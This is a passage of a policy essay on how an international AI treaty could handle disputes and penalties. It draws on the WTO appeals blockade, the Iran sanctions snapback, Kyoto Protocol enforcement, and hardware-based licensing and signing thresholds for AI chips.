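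Some of the best evidence for the American view concerns dumping, which means selling a product abroad for less than at home. Suppose a machine costs $100 in its home market and an exporter sells one abroad for $90 and another for $110. On average there is no dumping. US investigators used a method called zeroing, which counts the $110 sale as zero dumping instead of letting it offset the $90 sale, so the exporter appears to be dumping by $10. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing.

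But under a special rule in the agreement on dumping, if a clause has more than one permissible meaning, a panel must accept the national authority's reading when it is one of them. In the zeroing cases the judges held that the text had only one permissible meaning, so the rule made no difference. Howse, who thinks the system can manage without the old court, agrees that the court had ignored this rule.

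Defenders reply that the agreements are often vague and that judges have to give them some meaning. In 2016 all the living former members of the Appellate Body wrote that disagreeing with a decision does not prove that the court exceeded its mandate. This is true, but a government that thought a ruling wrong had little recourse. Governments could in principle correct an interpretation by agreeing on new text, but Van den Bossche acknowledges that trade negotiations were too deadlocked for that, and that some governments went to court to get what they couldn't negotiate.

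The text of the rules supports the United States on deadlines, since an appeal may "in no case" exceed 90 days. The Appellate Body blamed its delays on complex cases and a shortage of staff. Until 2011 it had asked the parties to agree to an extension. When it stopped asking, the United States objected, even in a case that the United States had won. Hart and Murrill suggest that the real grievance was the parties' loss of control. In 2019 the United States went further and argued that a late report was not a valid Appellate Body report, so members could adopt it only by positive consensus. This argument was possible because the rules set a deadline but specified no consequence for missing it.

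The third complaint is that the court treated its past rulings as binding. The court's supporters value consistency because it helps governments know what they may do. Howse read every panel report issued since the court closed and found that panels have continued to follow the old rulings, even though no court can now reverse a panel for departing from them. This suggests that many governments and panellists find the precedents useful. Emptying the court therefore did not remove the case law the United States objects to.

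Other governments tried to meet the American complaints. In October 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, produced a draft decision after months of talks. It required the parties' consent for any appeal longer than 90 days, denied that rulings create precedent and told the judges to decide only what a dispute required. The United States rejected it at once because it didn't address why the judges had felt free to break the rules. Van den Bossche suspects that Washington wanted to return to a system in which economic power counted for more. He is a former judge defending his own court, but the United States did take little part in Walker's talks and proposed no text. The blockade went much further than the American complaints required, because it disabled appeals in every kind of case, including those the United States had brought.

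### Appealing to an empty court

Under the 1994 rules, members can't consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal is complete. A losing member can therefore block adoption by filing an appeal that nobody will hear, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". Without adoption, the losing member faces no deadline to comply and no authorised retaliation.

Panels issued 29 reports between the court's closure and September 2023. Members adopted five, losing parties appealed 20 to the closed court, and four were still open. In total, 22 reports were then awaiting an appeal, including some from before the closure. The number has changed since, and some of the new cases do not involve the United States. In November 2025, for example, the European Union and Indonesia both appealed parts of a ruling on steel duties.

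The American appeal in a dispute over clean-energy tax credits shows how little a losing country now needs to argue. China complained in March 2024 about bonus credits for energy projects that use American steel and a minimum share of American components. A panel began work that September and reported on 30 January 2026, after 16 months instead of the permitted nine. The United States did not deny that the bonuses broke the rules, as Naidu (2026) explains in *Into the Void*. Its only defence was an exception for measures that protect public morals, citing Chinese practices such as forced labour.

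The panel rejected this, partly because projects using Chinese steel could still claim the ordinary credit and because the bonus also excluded steel from American allies. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonuses by 1 October 2026, according to *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu, 2026).

On 24 February the United States appealed. At the same meeting it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time, as Kanth reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026). The ruling had still not been adopted when the October date passed, so China could not ask the WTO to authorise retaliation. Naidu argues that the quality of a legal defence matters less when a government can keep a measure in place whatever the panel decides.

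Even an unadopted ruling may have some influence. China and Türkiye have twice asked members to delay considering a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars while they look for a settlement. Howse cites the continuing flow of cases as evidence that governments still trust panels, but the flow is much smaller than it was. Governments brought roughly 24 disputes a year up to 2019. They have brought about nine a year since September 2023, judging by the WTO's sequential case numbers, which had reached 646 with Brazil's complaint.

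Reform talks have produced little. In 2022 members promised to have a working system by 2024, but they missed that deadline. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, a day of discussions on WTO reform produced no meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). Separate talks on dispute settlement resumed in June, and a session in October considered making panel reports final. Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, who had led the reform talks before Yaoundé, said, "Are we stuck? Yes," according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

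### The interim appeal arrangement

As a substitute, a group of governments led by the European Union promised in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, which the 1994 rules allow if both parties to a dispute agree. Under their Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, three arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear each case. Their award is binding, and the winner can enforce it through the usual rules on compliance and retaliation.

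The arrangement began with 19 participants and had 26 by September 2023, including China, Japan and Brazil. If the European Union's 27 countries are counted separately rather than as one participant, almost a third of the WTO's members were taking part. The United States had not joined, and says the arrangement repeats the old court's faults. Galbraith and Wu write that China is also outside it, but Pahis lists China among the founders. Whether or not China belongs, the tax-credit case could not use the arrangement because the United States was not a participant.

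The first award under the arrangement came in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombia's duties on frozen fries from three European countries. The arbitrators took 74 days and wrote 39 pages. They also applied the special rule on dumping, to which the Appellate Body had given little weight, and this addressed one American complaint. Van den Bossche warns that it was a small case about a single measure, so it doesn't show that arbitrators could handle a large one as quickly.

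A second award, five months earlier, was made outside the arrangement. Türkiye and the European Union each had a case against the other, and in March 2022 they agreed to accept arbitration in both. They had already seen the panels' confidential reports. A government that is a complainant in one case and a defendant in another has a reason to accept such a deal, because it wants the other side to be bound too.

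That reason is much weaker for a government that expects mainly to be a defendant, or that can manage without rulings in its favour. The arrangement also depends on a promise its members make before a dispute begins. They still sign a binding agreement for each case, normally within 60 days of the panel's creation, when neither side knows who will win. If an AI treaty left appeals to voluntary arbitration, the most powerful state would probably stay outside, as it has at the WTO.

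### Keeping reviewers in office

An AI treaty needs a default for appointments as much as for rulings. The WTO already has one for panels, whose members the director-general chooses if the parties can't agree. An AI treaty could let the head of its secretariat fill any appeal seat that has been vacant for 60 days, using a list agreed in advance. Governments would have to agree on the list at the start, while they still wanted the treaty enough to compromise.

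Another option is to let judges stay until their successors arrive. The Appellate Body did something similar by allowing departing judges to finish their cases, and the United States objected that only the WTO's members could extend a term. A treaty that clearly allowed judges to stay would remove that objection. But a government that liked the current judges could then keep them in office by blocking their successors, so the extension works best with a limit of perhaps a year.

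Reappointment puts a different kind of pressure on judges, as Chang's case showed. A judge who wants a second term has a reason to avoid offending any government that can veto the reappointment. A single, longer term would remove that reason.

The review body's funding also needs a default. The WTO pays its appeals judges from its general budget, and the appeals court complained of having too few staff long before it lost its quorum. If members of an AI treaty couldn't agree on a budget, the previous year's could continue automatically. This wouldn't help if a large contributor withheld money, as the United States has done at the chemical weapons organisation, so the review body might also need a reserve large enough to finish its open cases.

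Appeals should also have a time limit, and the treaty should state what happens when it expires. If a panel's ruling became final whenever an appeal went undecided for 90 days, the tax-credit ruling would have become final on 25 May 2026. The United States' appeal to a court with no judges would then have delayed the ruling by three months.

That rule creates its own risk, because a government that expected to win most of its cases could block appointments and make every panel report final without review. Under either default, one side gains from having no judges. A treaty therefore needs the appointment rule first, with the time limit on appeals as a backup for when the court has judges but is slow.

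There is a serious argument against making the court so secure. The United States objected in part that the judges made new law and that governments had no practical way to overrule them. Blocking appointments was a crude remedy, but it was the only one a single dissatisfied government controlled. If an AI treaty removes it, members should have another way to correct an interpretation for future cases, perhaps by a large majority vote. Otherwise a powerful state might refuse to join, or leave after its first important defeat.

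Howse suggests a softer compromise for trade, in which the United States would accept a new appeal court's authority only case by case. Other countries could still benefit from the court because they trade heavily with one another. An AI agreement would lose much more under this arrangement, because its main purpose might be to restrain two or three governments, and each could refuse the cases that mattered.

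### Where trade disputes differ

Trade law can work despite delay because its remedies apply only to the future. A losing government has to change its policy, but it doesn't have to pay for harm done before the compliance deadline. If an illegal tariff costs another country $100 million a year, that country loses about $258 million over the 31 months of the official timetable and never recovers it. Governments have accepted this, partly because exporters can usually survive a few bad years and the tariff can still be removed afterward.

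Ten 90-day training runs could finish one after another in the same 31 months, so a ruling would come too late to stop them. Howse makes a similar point about the pandemic, when governments restricted trade in masks and medical equipment. A ruling up to three years later would not have helped anyone who needed them.

Equivalent retaliation is also difficult to apply. Arbitrators can estimate how much trade a tariff prevented, but the harm from a forbidden model that nobody has yet misused is much harder to estimate. And a government that expected a large military advantage might willingly accept any commercial loss.

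The tax-credit case also differed in its facts, because the challenged rules were in a published law and the United States admitted that they were inconsistent with its obligations. WTO panels can ask governments for information, but they have no inspectors to send to a suspected site. A panel asked to rule on 8.6 million missing chip-hours would have to rely on what inspectors had already established.

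Panels would be more useful for disputes about what an AI treaty means. For example, two companies might each do half the computing for one model and both stay under the limit, or a developer might train an old model further. Governments could disagree in good faith about whether either counts as a forbidden run. A panel could answer such questions before anyone had done either, when a few months of argument would do little harm.

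## Who must agree before a penalty, and what happens if they do not

The WTO's members stopped a losing state from blocking a ruling but left every state able to block the appointment of judges. An AI treaty would need to avoid that kind of deadlock without letting the accusing state secure a penalty by itself. Whether it can do both depends largely on how many votes a penalty requires.

### The arithmetic of votes

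Suppose *n* reviewers vote on a penalty. Of these, *a* will side with the accused state whatever the evidence, *r* will side with the accuser, and the rest are neutral. A penalty needs *q* votes. The accuser's side can't impose one alone if *q* is greater than *r*. The accused's side can't block one alone if everybody else adds up to at least *q*, so *q* can be no more than *n* − *a*. Both conditions hold when

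*r* < *q* ≤ *n* − *a*

If a panel has three reviewers on the accuser's side, three on the accused's side and three who are neutral, a penalty can require four, five or six votes. The accuser then has to persuade one, two or all three of the neutral reviewers. If a penalty needed only three votes, the accuser's side could impose it alone, and if it needed seven, the accused's side could block it alone.

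The best number within the range depends on how accurate the neutral reviewers are. Suppose each votes to penalise a guilty state 80% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Votes required | Neutral votes needed | Chance of penalising a guilty state | Chance of penalising an innocent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 99% | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 90% | 3% |
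| 6 | 3 | 51% | 0.1% |

Five votes seems sensible, but the 3% could rise to nearly 10% if all three neutral reviewers rely on the same faulty chip register.

A threshold in the middle of the range is also safer because the treaty's designers can't know how many reviewers will support each side. If a fourth reviewer sides with the accused, those four can block a penalty that requires six votes, but not one that requires five.

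In an agreement between two states with one vote each, no voting threshold *q* works. It would have to be more than one to stop each state from punishing the other at will, and at most one to stop the accused from blocking a penalty. Adding a neutral reviewer and requiring two votes would meet both conditions in principle, but the reviewer would decide every contested case, and the two governments would first have to agree on who it should be. Without a reviewer, they have to accept a veto, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Standing Consultative Commission.

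A treaty can also let a penalty take effect unless enough reviewers vote to stop it. The chemical weapons treaty uses a similar rule for inspections. In the nine-person example, the workable thresholds are still four, five and six votes, but abstentions help the accuser under this rule.

The WTO's reverse consensus is an extreme version, since one state's support is enough to adopt a ruling. But by then a panel of outsiders has already decided the case. In 2015 the UN Security Council gave some states a similar power to restore sanctions on Iran, without requiring a neutral ruling first.

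### How the Iran snapback worked

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. From 2006 the council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit the programme in return for relief from sanctions.

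*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) explains that if Iran broke the deal after the council had lifted the sanctions, the countries most worried about a breach could not be sure of having the votes to restore them. The negotiators' solution became known as the snapback.

A party with a complaint was first supposed to take it to a Joint Commission of the deal's members, which had 15 days to resolve it. The foreign ministers could then take another 15. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advisory board could give a non-binding opinion at the same time as the ministers or instead of them. The board had one member from each side and one independent member. The commission then had a few more days to consider the board's opinion, so the whole process took up to 35 days unless the members agreed to extend it. A party that was still dissatisfied could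 then notify the Security Council of what it considered "significant non-performance".

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) set the rest of the timetable. The council had 30 days from the notification to vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submitted such a draft within ten days, the council's president had to submit one. If the council did not adopt the draft, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reports that the vote for the resolution was unanimous, so Russia and China both accepted this arrangement.

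Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto" (Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, an update to their handbook on council procedure). Normally, a permanent member friendly to Iran could have vetoed new sanctions. Under the snapback, a permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto the draft resolution that kept them lifted. The draft would also fail if fewer than nine of the fifteen members supported it.

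Each of the five permanent members could in effect end the relief alone. Galbraith writes that any of the seven states in the deal could do so, but Germany and Iran had no veto. They could start the countdown but needed other countries to defeat the draft.

Galbraith suggests asking three things about any clause of this kind: who can trigger it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes. Any participating state could trigger the snapback if it believed another had seriously broken the deal, and the process took 30 days. Galbraith thought this protected against arbitrary use, but "with little room to spare". The low threshold seemed worth accepting because it was important to reaching the deal. For most future resolutions, Galbraith recommended a higher threshold. The council could, for example, require two permanent members or a majority of its members to trigger the clause.

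### The failed American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 but still notified the Security Council of Iranian violations in August 2020. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that the resolution named it as a participant. It added that the deal was a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it could not remove a right that the resolution had granted.

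Most of the council's members replied that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal because it had left. The council's president declined to act, and no draft came to a vote. In September the United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but nearly every other government acted as if they were not. The next US administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The American argument had some logic. If the notification was valid, the sanctions returned automatically, without a vote, because the council had not adopted a draft to stop them. But the resolution did not give anyone the authority to decide whether a notification was valid, so each government decided for itself.

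### The snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany had a better claim to use the procedure, since they had stayed in the deal. In January 2020, after Iran dropped its last operational limits, they referred the matter to the Joint Commission. The 15-day limit had little effect, because the parties soon extended it without setting a new deadline.

The three countries started the 30-day clock on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). According to a letter the United Nations (2025) circulated, the process had to begin with the deal's own dispute steps. Britain's representative replied that a notification was "all that is required" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The resolution's wording supports Britain, because the operative paragraph mentions only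 a notification. The dispute steps appear in the deal, which the resolution endorsed and attached.

No member of the council had to prove its case to a neutral body. France told the council that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal, citing reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear programmes. Iran denied breaking the deal. China and Russia blamed the United States for leaving the deal.

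South Korea, which held the presidency, submitted the required draft, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. Under the ordinary rule, a proposal to impose the sanctions would have had the nine votes it needed, but Russia or China could have vetoed it and kept the sanctions lifted.

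The 30 days also gave the two sides a last chance to bargain. The three European countries had offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious talks. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA to resume cooperation. Russia and China then proposed extending the nuclear deal by six months, but the proposal failed on 26 September by the same 4–9 vote. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) gives the reasons: France complained that Iran still had not been open about the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, and Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with dates.

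The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported. Russia's representative had already told the council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran called the process null and void. Russia maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the council's business with Iran's nuclear programme, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

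The restored UN resolutions on Iran provided for a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to monitor them. The Security Council never appointed the experts because it had to choose them by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). In September 2026, the IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the council for breaking its nuclear obligations. A day later, Russia and China were opposing a push to reactivate the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September, they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven members supported it.

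The reversed vote therefore worked as its designers intended, but only for the decision it covered. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning in 2025, but a year later they could still veto the monitors. The harm the UN sanctions have done to Iran is hard to measure, because the United States already had its own sanctions, and Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But the UN sanctions depend on governments to apply them, and Russia and China, two of the most powerful, deny that they are in force.

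### A fixed penalty under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, required a semi-independent body to find a violation before a penalty could apply. Industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Expert teams checked their reports, and an enforcement branch of ten members serving as individuals ruled on suspected violations.

If the members could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the others. With all ten members voting, the three-quarters rule required at least eight votes, so three members siding with the accused could use it to block a decision, but two could not.

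Once the branch found that a country had exceeded its limit, the rules fixed the main penalty, so nobody had to negotiate its size in each case. The country lost 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would lose 130 million tonnes, and the extra 30 million would remove some of the benefit of delaying cuts. The country also had to submit a plan for getting back within its limits, and it lost the right to sell emission allowances.

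Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were far above that target. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave the protocol. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying and complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, shortly before the first period ended. Canada never faced the penalty because it left well before the branch could have ruled on whether it had met its target.

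A country could avoid the penalty without leaving the protocol. Japan and Russia stayed in but declined to accept limits for the second period, so if either had exceeded its first limit, it would have had no later allowance to lose. The protocol also required an amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and its members never adopted one.

The enforcement branch had more success when the penalty was the immediate loss of something the treaty controlled. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because of weaknesses in how the country measured its emissions. Greece improved its system and regained its trading rights that November. An AI treaty would have similar leverage if every member's chips needed regular permission from the treaty's institutions.

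### Who would sign the rules

Treaty designers are already interested in such controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which four include kill switches for chips and three include operating licences. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let an executive council disable chips whose use it could not verify. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only the technical measures, not the institutions that would settle disputes and decide penalties.

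In *Part III* of a study of FlexHEG devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider who would control the devices. They distinguish rules, which apply to every chip equally, from licences, which let an authority single out a particular owner. A rule might prevent all chips from training a model above a certain size. Punishing one state for hiding a data centre would require licences or some similar control.

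In the basic design, a chip accepts new rules only if all of a small group of "approvers" have signed them. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would build their public keys into the chip. Because the hardware enforces positive consensus, the rules are hard to abuse, but the approver most willing to take risks can keep them lax. More approvers would also make agreement slower.

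Alternatively, *k* signatures out of *n* could be enough. Blocking a change would then take *n* − *k* + 1 refusals (Aarne and Petrie write *n* − *k*, which is one too few). If a change needs six of nine signatures, three refusals still leave six, so a block takes four. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to veto a change. Otherwise, the other states might slow down a type of chip that one state mainly uses, or try to force that state to share its technology.

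Each version of the rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that owners could not keep using an old version with weaker limits. A chip whose rules had expired would lock. If the approvers failed to agree on the next version, every chip would lock, including those of states that had done nothing wrong. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could exploit this by refusing to sign.

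Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the current version to avoid a general shutdown. Choosing that number is difficult. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for a hidden data centre. If two of three approvers must sign, any two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. With two approvers, the problem is the same as in the vote arithmetic, because requiring one signature allows secret extensions and requiring two lets either side shut down both.

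Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, but a state could claim that the chips in its hidden data centre had been lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers every signature, to prevent the state from approving two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

A state that leaves the treaty creates another difficulty. In 2020 governments could ignore an American notification they considered invalid, but a chip can only check whether a signature is genuine, not whether the signer is still entitled to give it. If every approver must sign each change, removing a departed state's key would require that state's signature. An AI treaty would have to settle this before the chips were built, perhaps by letting the remaining approvers remove a key after a fixed notice period.

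### Licences that lapse

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same study, describes refusing to renew a temporary licence as the only reliable kind of remote off switch for a chip. If an authority gave the chip a permanent licence and tried to revoke it after the owner broke the treaty, the owner could block the revocation, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. A temporary licence avoids this problem because it expires unless the authority renews it, and the owner can't forge a renewal.

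Scher and Thiergart think a firmware update might add such licences to some existing chips. The operator could bring each renewal into the data centre on a physical drive, so the chips would not need an internet connection.

Chips stop working if their licences are not renewed, so the number of signatures needed for a renewal determines who can stop them by refusing to sign. Suppose nine governments hold keys, of which three are friendly to the accused and three to the accuser.

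| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Who controls the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Any friend of the accused can keep the chips running |
| 5 | 5 | The accuser's side needs two neutral governments to refuse |
| 9 | 1 | Any government can stop the chips |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the first arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough, as a protection against abuse. It would protect small countries well, but if one of those major states is accused, it can renew its own licences and avoid any penalty. The last arrangement lets any government shut off everyone else's chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this concentration of power as the main objection to remote disablement, ahead of any technical problem.

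Even in the middle case, if a neutral government forgets to sign, that counts against the accused. A cyberattack on a few signing offices could have the same effect. One solution is to give the keys to the treaty's secretariat and require it to renew every licence unless the authorised body has found a violation. The hardware would still need a signature every month, but a deadlock among the reviewers would no longer block renewals. The states would have to trust the secretariat to follow that instruction under pressure, so it might be safer to divide its key among several officials.

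The treaty could also include a baseline ruleset that lets a chip keep doing certain kinds of work after its licence or rules expire. Small clusters with slow outside connections could run anything, because their owners could probably get that much computing elsewhere. Larger clusters could run workloads that the authorities had approved in advance, such as a particular AI model with its safeguards in place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights.

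A baseline reduces the harm of a wrongful penalty, so reviewers can act on weaker evidence. If a wrongful shutdown does as much harm as a rightful one does good, the earlier threshold rule requires reviewers to be at least 50% sure. If the baseline avoids four-fifths of the harm while still stopping large training runs, the threshold falls to about 17%.

The drawback is that the baseline has to be permanent to be worth much, so nobody can reliably fix mistakes in it. An owner who finds a loophole can let the licence expire and then exploit the loophole. Approving a model permanently is also risky, since people may discover its dangers only after its release. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being confined to the baseline indefinitely, because they could not then develop the most advanced AI.

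They also consider a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. Owners would then have no reason to fear abusive new restrictions. But the treaty could not respond to a new danger by tightening its rules, so it would have to start very strict.

### The case for penalties without review

The strongest argument for leaving people out is deterrence, which a vote could weaken. In the earlier invented example, the monitoring software caught 90% of violations, and 77% were left after the human checks. Suppose the final vote goes against a guilty state only half the time because its allies protect it. The overall chance of a penalty is then about 38%, so the penalty would have to be about 2.6 times the expected gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. If a penalty followed every alarm, it would have to be only 1.1 times the gain.

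Powerful states can also use a vote to protect their friends, as Russia and China did for Iran when they vetoed the monitors. A rule built into a chip applies equally to every state, regardless of how powerful it is or who its friends are.

Automatic rules can also constrain people who don't care about sanctions. Aarne and Petrie point out that smuggled chips would still block forbidden work. By contrast, an agreement that relies on verification needs an outside threat to make people comply. A state also can't suddenly abandon rules it cannot rewrite, although one that can make its own chips could gradually replace the restricted ones. The chips could check compliance locally, so their owners might have to reveal less to foreign inspectors.

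Prevention is more attractive than punishment here. If a chip blocks the operation that would take a training run over the limit, nobody has to accuse anyone. A false alarm would interrupt one run, avoiding much of the harm of a preset penalty on a whole country.

Automated enforcement by chips works only for rules that a chip can check. An AI model that finds security flaws can help someone repair a computer system or break into it, and the computation may be the same in both cases, so a chip may be unable to tell them apart. A developer could also get around a limit on training computation by building one large system from several smaller networks, each trained below the limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that the chips would have no straightforward way to recognise these networks as parts of one system. It suggests that developers report their training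 runs so that a regulator can look for suspicious groups of similar runs, which would reintroduce human review.

### Whether verification alone would be more stable

Aarne and Petrie study hardware that could enforce rules, yet they conclude that an agreement relying only on verification would probably be more stable. In such an agreement, the chips would report what they had done but would not block anything. If one state cheated, the other could abandon the limits too.

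Their argument rests on a simple model with two rival states. If both keep the agreement, each gets a value of 1. If one breaks it, the other does the same as soon as it finds out, and they race to develop AI. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. Otherwise one side wins, and it values victory at *U*. The state that cheated first wins with probability *w*. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

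*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

In one example, Aarne and Petrie assume that victory is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and that a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. The agreement is then stable as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They argue that the risk should be higher in a race without any coordination.

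If the value of victory, *U*, is 2, the highest safe chance of winning drops from 74% to 56%. In the model, a state never gains by cheating, even if it is certain to win, when the risk of catastrophe, *d*, exceeds 1 − 1/*U*, or 33% when *U* is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*U*, which would be 67%, so their model is more favourable to agreements on this point than they state.

The comparison between the two types of agreement depends on *w*. If each side can see what the other's chips are doing and has unrestricted chips of its own, it can respond quickly, so cheating first gives only a small lead. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a flaw might free all its own chips while its rival's remain locked, and it could refuse to sign the update that would unlock them. Suppose *w* is 55% in the first case and 80% in the second. With the other figures unchanged,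 the expected value of cheating is 0.74 under verification and 1.08 under enforcement, so a state gains by cheating only under enforcement.

These two values of *w* are invented, and the argument depends on a flaw that can be exploited on many chips at once. If a state had to open each chip by hand, its lead would grow slowly and enforcement would look much better. Enforcement could also be more stable if a few hours of unrestricted computing were enough for a decisive advantage, because verification would reveal the violation too late. Aarne and Petrie did not find that scenario plausible in 2025.

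They also acknowledge a serious weakness in verification. Both states would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, they could immediately start a fast and dangerous race. In the model, this higher risk of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive, but it would also make any collapse that did happen far worse, which matters if governments sometimes miscalculate.

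Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it may be. A government would presumably rather lose to a rival state than have everyone die. If *w* is 70%, the expected value of cheating in the original model is 0.95, so the agreement holds. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, that value rises to 1.03 and cheating becomes the better choice. Aarne and Petrie recognise that this would make cheating more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low.

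A state that is far ahead may also prefer not to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it gains from joining only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 17%. The weaker state might then have to offer concessions.

The model also leaves out false alarms, the omission that matters most for a review layer. Aarne and Petrie assume that a state abandons the agreement when it detects cheating, but they note that real behaviour would include many suspicious acts that fall short of clear violations. Under an agreement that relies on verification alone, withdrawal is the main penalty, and a government could impose it because of a broken meter. In the earlier invented example, the first check passes on between three and four false cases a year. If either state treated one of those as proof of cheating, the agreement would probably collapse within months. If both waited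 for an inspection, a false case would get past it about once every 27 years.

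## What happens while reviewers deliberate

A suspected data centre can keep computing while reviewers gather evidence and vote. If it is large enough, it could finish a forbidden run before the accused government has to reply.

### How much computing fits into a delay

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and give a suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a precision often used for training. If developers achieve 40% of that in practice, 100,000 chips perform

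100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second

At that rate they pass the limit in about seven hours. In five days they perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17 times the limit. The draft agreement estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so five days would be enough time for four training runs of that size.

| Suspected cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Computing in five days |
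|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 0.17 times the limit |
| 10,000 chips | 2.9 days | 1.7 times |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 17 times |
| 1,000,000 chips | 42 minutes | 170 times |

With 1,000 chips the five-day wait is harmless, provided the run has only just begun. If the chips had already been working on it for 25 days when the alarm went off, they would need only about four more. What matters is the time left:

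time left = (limit − computing that may already have gone into the run) ÷ computing per second

The time for review should therefore depend on the size of the suspected cluster and on how much of its past computing is unexplained. If a treaty gave reviewers half the time left, they would have two weeks for a new run on 1,000 chips but only three and a half hours for one on 100,000. No government could explain a classified workload that quickly. Reviewers can properly review a large cluster only if its computing stops in the meantime.

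These times are rough estimates, and several things would shorten them. An H100 is about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, and newer chips are faster still. Reviewers would also have to count clusters that might be working together as one, since a hundred well-connected sites with 1,000 chips each could pass the limit almost as quickly as a single site with 100,000.

### What a freeze would stop

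An interim freeze could cover much less than a whole data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes between restrictions on training, post-training (further training that refines a model), and inference (running a finished model). If a dangerous model already exists, a halt has to cover inference. If the alarm is about an oversized training run, stopping the training would usually be enough, and the operator could go on serving customers.

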